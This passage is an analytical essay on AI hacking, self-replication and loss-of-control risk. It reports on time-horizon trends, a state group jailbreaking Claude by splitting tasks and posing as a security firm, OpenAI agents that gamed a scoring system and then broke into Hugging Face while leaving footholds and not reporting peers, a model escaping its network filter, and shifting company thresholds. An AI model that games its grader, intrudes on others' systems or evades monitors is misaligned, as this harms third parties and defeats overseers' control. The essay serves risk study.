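At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs, each on a different network. With enough computing power, they could all take place in the same week. No criminal group or intelligence agency has thousands of experts to spare to do the same.

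### Twenty-seven hours is not a campaign

Hacking tests have too few long tasks, so it helps to look at software work more generally. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, introduced the "50% time horizon". METR times people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is how long people take to do the tasks at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish such tasks in much less than 27 hours.

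The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year.

The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. If that took about 1,000 hours of work, the AI time horizon would have to double just over five times to match it, which would happen by mid-2028 on the current trend. But this extrapolation is shaky even if the trend continues, because METR's figures come largely from software tasks with answers a computer can check.

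AI companies improve their models through extensive practice on problems with checkable answers, and progress has been slower on other tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A covert hacking campaign offers few ways to check whether it is working. An intruder who has seen no reaction for a month may be well hidden, or the defenders may be watching quietly.

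A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low for work in which one mistake can give the attacker away. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. The longest task it could complete with probability p would then be

27 hours × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5).

For an 80 per cent chance of success this gives 8.7 hours, and for 99 per cent about 24 minutes. Real models can recover from some errors, and real defenders miss many, so the true figures could be much better for the attacker. But a test that lets a model retry after failing measures something quite different from an operation where the first failure may alert the target.

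A worm doesn't need long campaigns, though. Copying a model to a new server took less than an hour in Palisade's tests, and if defenders caught one copy, others could keep spreading elsewhere. Long campaigns matter much more for attacks on infrastructure.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The strongest results come from closed models, which companies keep on guarded servers. A worm that carries its own model would more likely use an open-weight one, so its hacking ability would depend on how quickly open-weight models catch up to closed ones.

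The Decoder reports that in tests AISI published in July 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones on single challenges and seven months behind on The Last Ones. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, later became the first open-weight model to finish The Last Ones. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average in a joint test by the British and US governments, while GLM-5.2, the model that directed Anthropic's experimental worm, reached step 11 and the leading US models reached 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half the work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*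 reports that Kimi K3 was also far behind the US models at exploiting flaws, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

Moonshot tried to limit this risk in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That doubled the failure rate, but the score was still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. The model probably kept most of its ability because much of hacking is ordinary skill with software, which a company can't remove without making the model worse at programming. Moonshot released the weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could now train the missing material back in.

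Removing the material was still worthwhile because it makes misuse slightly harder and may give defenders some time, though perhaps not much. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can solve Zero Energy should appear in the first half of 2027. Criminals already use the open models that are available. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC on attackers' use of "cheap, capable open models".

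A worm that had to run on whatever machines it captured would be further behind, because it would need a smaller model than these.

### The level that AI has reached

At the end of 2026, the best models match or beat skilled professionals at exploiting known flaws and at working their way through small, unmonitored networks. They are also far cheaper than professionals and can run in much larger numbers. They are superhuman in parts of hacking but not across the whole field, since GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges. They are also not superhuman in general, as the same generation of models failed to meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

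An AI therefore doesn't need to be a superintelligence to break into ordinary company networks. For networks without active defenders, this largely settles the hacking part of the first step, copying. It also settles part of the third step, because many systems that people depend on, such as hospital records and payment systems, run on ordinary office computers. Colonial Pipeline stopped its fuel deliveries after an attack on such computers.

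Survival on hacked networks remains almost untested. Nobody was looking for the intruder in AISI's ranges, and the Astra models experimented until something worked, which might set off many alarms on a network with a security team. Some of Irregular's 22 short challenges involve evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But staying hidden for weeks from people who are hunting for other copies of the AI is much harder than these brief exercises. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should make the results much more informative about survival.

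### Simulated industrial plants

There is even less evidence about physical damage. AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, with seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts.

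Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even 7 per cent could be enough for an attacker who can try many plants, as long as a failed attempt at one doesn't lead the others to disconnect. Later models would probably do better, given how much models have improved on company networks.

But Cooling Tower is one simulated plant with no defenders, and the model started with access to its network. An AI attacking a real plant would have as little chance to practise as the human teams whose mistakes spoiled the attacks in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, even if it ran thousands of copies of itself.

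Finishing the range also doesn't show how much lasting harm an attack would do. At the smaller of the two Polish heat plants, for example, staff undid the attack before any customer lost heating. To find out whether an AI could do worse, researchers would need to simulate a plant whose operators can switch to manual control and repair the damage, and measure how long the plant stayed out of action.

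## Incidents involving AI systems in use, 2025 and 2026

AISI's ranges had no defenders, and in the worm experiments researchers told the AI to spread. Real incidents are messier, but they involve networks whose owners never agreed to a test, and sometimes agents that did things nobody asked for. People ordered the best-known attack of 2025, but AI agents started one themselves in July 2026.

### Spies who used Claude

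In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

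Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and decided at a few points whether to exploit a weakness Claude had found, whether to use the passwords it had stolen, and which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes each, one person could approve 48 break-ins in an eight-hour day, so the number of skilled hackers would do little to limit the number of attacks.

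Claude also made mistakes that a competent human hacker wouldn't. It often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of these errors matter less than they seem to, because an agent that tries a false password finds out at once that it doesn't work. A mistaken belief that nobody has noticed the intrusion is much more dangerous for the attacker, because nothing corrects it until it is too late.

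The hackers relied mostly on existing open-source tools, so the campaign depended more on speed and organisation than on ingenuity. It is good evidence that an AI well short of superintelligence can multiply what a skilled team does, but little evidence about whether an AI would start such an attack on its own. Claude is trained to refuse such work, and the hackers got around this by claiming to work for security companies and splitting the attack into tasks that looked innocent. They stole information and, as far as Anthropic reported, destroyed nothing.

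Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, over about ten days. It could do this because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. If hackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no supplier could cut off their access, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than Claude was in 2025.

Attacks like this have become faster. Michael Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed. Within an hour, the attacker's AI agent exploited a flaw in one program, reached an internal database and copied it out.

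### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. It was the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an attack without anyone's authorisation. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see what they could do.

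METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two of its three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, had argued with Richard Ngo about rogue AI in 2024, and the third was Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Karnofsky had used. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They relied on AI to analyse most of this material because there was so much of it, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable.

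| Date in July | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Agents start a message board and get access to the internet |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins that somebody had left exposed online |
| 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Agents get administrator-level access; many agents' runs end |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible |
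| 19 | An alert about a different break-in leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face and stops the tests |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. Each had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited in the way the test required, and agents stuck on these started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that a shared service for installing software also let them leave notes for one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

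Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI reports in its technical account that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct hidden text for any task. But they expected the scoring system to read the record of their actions and reject answers they had got by cheating, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. OpenAI (2026), in its first announcement, said they wanted the test's solutions. The agents could already produce the right answers, which fits METR's explanation better.

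The agents broke into another company because they were wrong about how their work would be marked. The check they expected didn't exist. As METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting the text they had generated on the first day.

### Why so many joined

About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR looked at 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, and found that over 90 per cent joined quickly, although some may have taken part only briefly. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

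Karnofsky's argument assumed that large numbers of AIs would coordinate against people, and it was hard to see why they would. These agents coordinated without any hostile aim, because they were copies of two models with similar training and had the same problem. But an inclination to help a peer cheat on a test is very different from a shared wish to overthrow anybody. We can't tell from the incident whether the same agents would have gone along with something much worse, and METR's investigation didn't cover that question.

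The other agents also failed as a safeguard. According to Axios, only a handful of the 1,200 considered telling OpenAI, and none did. Nobody had given these agents the job of watching other agents, so their failure doesn't show that AI can't do it. A separate reviewing model that OpenAI later ran on some of the records flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it gives customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had neither, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would attack infrastructure.

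### What a crowd of agents could do

The agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. The agents found previously unknown flaws both in the software OpenAI used to contain them and at Hugging Face. Because these were working systems with real defenders, the attack is stronger evidence of hacking ability than the attacks on simulated networks.

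METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. One reason is that some agents sacrificed their own chances of success to test whether a trick would work, which could require breaking their own copy of the task. Agents that were running out of time volunteered for these tests or gave in to pressure from "recruiters". A single agent couldn't have run those experiments because the first one would have ended its work. One agent acted as a manager and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

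Running 1,200 copies of the same model did not solve every problem. Agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes got into conflicts. Their goal was to find a general way to fool the scoring system, but they never found one in the period METR studied. Copies of the same model can all share a mistaken belief, and no agent tested the one behind this effort by submitting a generated answer and reporting the score.

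### Damage, copies and footholds

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face, obtained production passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models or data, and a check of the company's published software found it clean. Other people build products from what Hugging Face hosts, so tampering with it could have spread the damage much further.

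The damage was limited partly because the agents weren't trying to cause any. Axios reports that one agent considered deleting or restarting some of Hugging Face's systems but held back because of "huge ethical risks", while continuing to use its stolen access. For a couple of days, the agents' own scruples were one of the things protecting the company's servers. An agent working for a saboteur might have used the same access to delete or restart those systems.

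There is no public evidence that any agent copied its own weights. OpenAI's list of what the agents took from Hugging Face doesn't include weights, though that doesn't prove that no agent tried to copy its own. The agents also had little reason to copy themselves, since OpenAI was already running thousands of them and launched more on 10 and 11 July. They differed in an important way from the rogue AI that Segerie and Wijk discussed, because they relied on OpenAI to run them and stopped when its runs ended.

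The agents left footholds at both companies. At Hugging Face they installed a small program that kept fetching new commands, and inside OpenAI they created accounts with administrator rights. Responders at OpenAI later removed 22 such accounts and began rebuilding the affected systems. Most worryingly, on 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also got control of part of the network where OpenAI does its research. That is closer to a developer's guarded weights than anything in the laboratory experiments, though it isn't the same as having the weights.

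### Who stopped it

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack, so OpenAI didn't stop it. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified. METR doesn't know why. The remaining agents showed less interest, partly because nothing from Hugging Face had helped with the scoring. Hugging Face's defenders shut them out on 13 July.

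Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents had been leaving notes for each other since May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents in the same test, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service, OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and removed the agents' access. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way to communicate the next day.

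These agents could get around a fix within a day, which is part of what ARA means by adjusting to obstacles. They were also inside a well-funded AI company for 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, before an alert led to a full response. A typical company takes about that long to notice an intruder. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it ended the incident easily. It stopped the tests within a day, shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, except for one version it found later, and locked away the weights. An AI running on stolen or rented servers would have been much harder to switch off.

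### A gap in the filter, September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work straight after the attack and tightened security in its research clusters, but a research model still got out on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service.

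The escape was minor, since the model got limited access to the internet and IANS reports no attack on anyone. But OpenAI's safety case, a formal argument that the training was safe, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The company stopped the training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed.

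The pause ended on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI has since barred internet access for this kind of training. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would be quick enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but somebody would have to notice the attack and give the order, and in July nobody noticed in time.

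### Notes for the next agent

Some smaller incidents come closer to the early steps of self-replication. In June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents were writing on a German wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that they did this partly to save information in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

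This is a real but tiny example of AI agents adapting while a person tried to remove something they had made. The agents preserved notes, and they depended on OpenAI to launch another agent that might read those notes. Similar notes helped later copies in Anthropic's experiments, so it would be wrong to dismiss these as harmless.

Another agent, an experimental one called ROME, acquired resources while in training. *AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox, Opened SSH Tunnels, and Mined Crypto* reports that it opened a hidden connection to an outside server and began mining cryptocurrency on the GPUs it was training on. Mining turns computing power into money, but somebody else was already paying for those GPUs, and an agent that has started mining is still far from earning enough to cover its own costs.

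Models from more than one company have behaved this way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. In most of the cases described in detail, an agent couldn't finish its task in the intended way and looked for another way.

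### Power and water

Very few of these incidents have involved the systems that keep people alive. The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies around the start of 2026. Dragos found that the intruders used Claude for much of the work. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's industrial controls as a valuable target, but attempts to log in to it failed.

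The first barrier to attacking a utility is knowing which of its many computers matter, and AI may lower it. The intruders apparently had no special background in industrial systems. They still got no further than an ordinary login page, so they never reached the stage that required the skills attackers needed in Ukraine and Poland. As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of an AI-assisted attack cutting off anyone's power or water. Human teams carried out the most serious recent attacks on utilities, such as those in Poland.

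### Flaws found faster than people fix them

According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws.

If the number of flaws has doubled and attackers still exploit the same percentage, they are exploiting twice as many, or roughly 1,400 this year compared with fewer than 700 last year. But defenders now know about tens of thousands of flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden until an attacker found them. A publicly listed flaw is a risk until somebody fixes it, but each fix leaves a worm with one fewer way to spread.

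Much therefore depends on how fast people fix the flaws. Large companies can move quickly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any full year before, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Smaller projects, often run by volunteers, are struggling more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. The ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent had a fix. So far AI has sped up the finding of flaws far more than the fixing, although Rohlf had expected it to help defenders more than attackers.

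Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, and found two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the fixes came out on 21 October 2026. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to turn the flaws into a working attack before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

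By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. This is encouraging, but five days is weak evidence, because Code Red and Slammer both struck weeks or months after the patches for them came out. The episode does show that defenders can react within days when they are frightened enough, whereas many owners of computers that Code Red infected did not react that quickly.

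A flaw shared by most web servers would be ideal for a small worm like Slammer. An AI worm would gain less from it because few of those servers have GPUs. It would mostly use the servers to host an agent harness or launch further attacks.

### No known self-sustaining AI

Nobody has publicly reported an AI that runs on servers outside anyone's control, buys or steals its own computing power, and keeps itself going. How much this lack of reports shows depends on the kind of AI one is looking for.

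It is fairly good evidence against a large and growing population. If 100 copies had escaped in early July and their number had grown by 5 per cent a day, as in the earlier example, there would have been about 150,000 by early December. At a dollar an hour for each chip, they would have been using $3.6 million worth of computing a day, and somebody would very probably have noticed the missing money or the busy chips.

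A hundred AI copies that never multiplied would use $2,400 worth of computing a day, and we can infer almost nothing about them from the lack of reports. OpenAI missed much of what its own agents were doing on its own machines for weeks, and outsiders have even less information. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. A victim with fewer AI experts might well have blamed an ordinary criminal gang.

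The absence of rogue AI populations also covers only a short time. Models have been able to break into a server and start a working copy there, at least under easy laboratory conditions, only since about the beginning of 2026. No model could have started a rogue population before then, so the earlier years without one shouldn't count as evidence that self-copying AI can be contained. The agents that did escape in 2026 were trying to get better test scores, which they could do from the servers they were already on.

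## Expert judgement: company thresholds, official assessments and forecasts

Nobody has reported an AI population that sustains itself outside human control, so companies and governments have had to judge the danger in advance. In 2023 leading AI companies treated replication as one of the main warning signs. By late 2026 they had largely dropped it from their thresholds, even though AI systems had become far better at replication.

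### How Anthropic's trigger disappeared

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. One of its triggers for stronger safeguards was "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in the discussion of the 2024 forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer have to apply them automatically.

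The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason. The company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were, but later decided that ARA, at the level it had originally chosen, didn't require the stronger safeguards. In the same update, it added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research.

The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the 2024 policy for mentioning replication only in a parenthesis. It also noted that the 2023 policy had aimed at "containment", which covers both a model copying out its own weights and a thief stealing them, whereas the 2024 policy dealt only with security.

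By then, Anthropic was more worried about AI that stays inside the company. In May 2025 it explained that its threat models for automated AI research mostly involve AI systems sabotaging the company from within, rather than stolen weights. Ngo had made a similar argument against Segerie.

The July 2026 version of the policy has four thresholds, and none of them is replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The fourth covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Such an AI needs only a "moderate capacity" for acting on its own and deceiving people. Anthropic therefore thinks an AI could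 help cause a catastrophe without being superhuman or escaping, if people have already given it enough access.

### What OpenAI counts as replication

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, assigned its highest risk level to a model that could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild". In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had completed some steps of replication tasks but scored 0 per cent on the full tasks in 100 trials.

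OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved replication from the "tracked" categories to the "research" categories. The company tests for tracked categories before major releases and ties them to specific safeguards, but it studies research categories without setting a limit. OpenAI said it made the change because the threat models for replication weren't yet mature enough.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slowly growing population of AI copies might fail the last criterion, because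 people would have time to respond.

OpenAI's definition of ARA is also unusually narrow. The AI must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. Hacking is one of those abilities, so a worm that spreads by hacking counts as a cybersecurity risk instead. That leaves mostly fraud and similar crimes, and it is hard to see how they would do enough damage. If 100,000 copies each stole $30 a day, they would take about $1.1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI counts as severe. The definition leaves out the most obvious way for a self-copying AI to do harm, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI found this threat model immature.

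OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has three tiers for loss of control. An AI in the second tier is roughly as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI lists the ability to acquire resources "against active countermeasures" only in the third tier, where the AI outperforms the world's leading experts.

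OpenAI thus classes the ability to survive determined opposition as above human level. It gives no evidence for putting this ability in its top tier, and calls the tiers exploratory. Greenblatt's lower estimate covered only the basic tasks of ARA, but Wijk thought AIs of roughly human ability might survive even a concerted effort to remove them.

### Critical, and then released

OpenAI has a limit for hacking, and one of its models has reached it. Under the 2025 framework, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI warned that this could lead to catastrophe through attacks on military or industrial systems, or on its own infrastructure. It promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate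 safeguards.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and says the largest planned training run would stay on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching limits that mostly dated from 2023. The changes OpenAI announced in August concern monitoring, alignment and security in general, and don't include a separate limit for replication.

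A more basic weakness of the old framework was that its thresholds only worked if the company judged the model correctly. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought the models in that attack might already have crossed OpenAI's own red lines.

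OpenAI aims for its new monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A single replication took about an hour in Palisade's experiments, so this would probably be fast enough to stop a population of copies from growing, but not always fast enough to stop the first copy.

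OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the company's first model at the Critical level. By then OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and extended its monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind.

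Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, so a model can reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk without being superhuman at every kind of hacking, let alone in general. The framework therefore implies that a catastrophe, as OpenAI defines it, doesn't require superintelligence. But that definition starts at thousands of deaths, far short of a global catastrophe.

### Why the companies stopped using replication as a threshold

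Neither company has said it downgraded replication because the risk had fallen. OpenAI said it might make replication a tracked category again in response to further research.

In their stated reasons, the companies come closer to admitting that replication was a poor measure. Anthropic had set its trigger at a level that turned out not to be dangerous enough, and OpenAI couldn't convincingly explain how replication alone would cause severe harm. Replication experiments since 2024 partly support these reasons.

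The suspicion that companies dropped the threshold because their models were about to cross it is more reasonable for 2026 than for 2024, when GPT-4o was scoring zero. Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so the original trigger would almost certainly have been met by now. This would have changed little in practice for Anthropic, which had already applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 over concerns about biological weapons.

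Companies have a financial interest in thresholds that don't stop them, and the thresholds that replaced replication are harder to check. Outsiders could at least test whether a model could replicate. For its AI research threshold, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed it, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

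These changes are therefore weak evidence about the size of the danger.

### Governments and international bodies

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union named autonomous replication and adaptation without human permission as one way an AI might evade human oversight and create severe risks. At the same summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, so Anthropic and OpenAI could later change theirs.

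The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not enough to make it possible, and that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Its criterion is whether an AI has enough ability to undermine human control in its particular situation, so superintelligence isn't a condition. The report came out in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

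Chinese institutions have kept replication more prominent. A national standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets a yellow line as an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and a red line for risks that the developers consider intolerable. When the laboratory tested models for self-replication that year, most stayed below the yellow line, some reasoning models crossed it, and none crossed the red line.

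A yellow line resembles the checkpoint that Anthropic used from 2024, and it suits an ability that is worth watching but not dangerous in itself. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable, could threaten human survival. That worst case does depend on superhuman AI.

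### Named experts

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 ARC Evals report, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He argues that training rewards AI for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in much the same way, though they were trying to get a better score rather than gain power.

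Christiano's argument is about motive, and it doesn't specify how capable the AI has to be. In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), he described people handing more and more of the economy to AI systems until they could no longer recover from a widespread failure. That scenario requires AI systems that are collectively more powerful than the people who rely on them, but not a single superintelligence or any hacking. Geoffrey Hinton, speaking at the same event in Toronto, said explicitly that he was worried about superintelligence.

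Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026. He considers current models low-risk even though they can already hack and copy themselves, so he evidently thinks the danger requires something more, although his estimate doesn't show how much more. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, seem to agree that the largest danger comes from more capable AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

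The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with all of them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people and institutions take years or decades to adopt a new technology for important work, which leaves time to adapt. They expect defenders to use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and they would rather make society resilient than try to keep dangerous abilities out of every model. The harms they take most seriously, such as accidents, misuse and concentrated power, don't require superhuman AI, but they doubt that these would amount to a takeover.

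The events of 2026 give them some support. Website owners reacted to the PHP flaws within days, and OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack. But only about 4 per cent of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had a fix, so institutions don't always adapt as fast as AI finds problems. Their argument is also weaker for AI agents inside AI companies, which adopt new models almost immediately.

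### Surveys that separate catastrophe from extinction

Most surveys don't distinguish the levels of harm. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely they thought AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent. The question excludes catastrophes from which humanity would recover.

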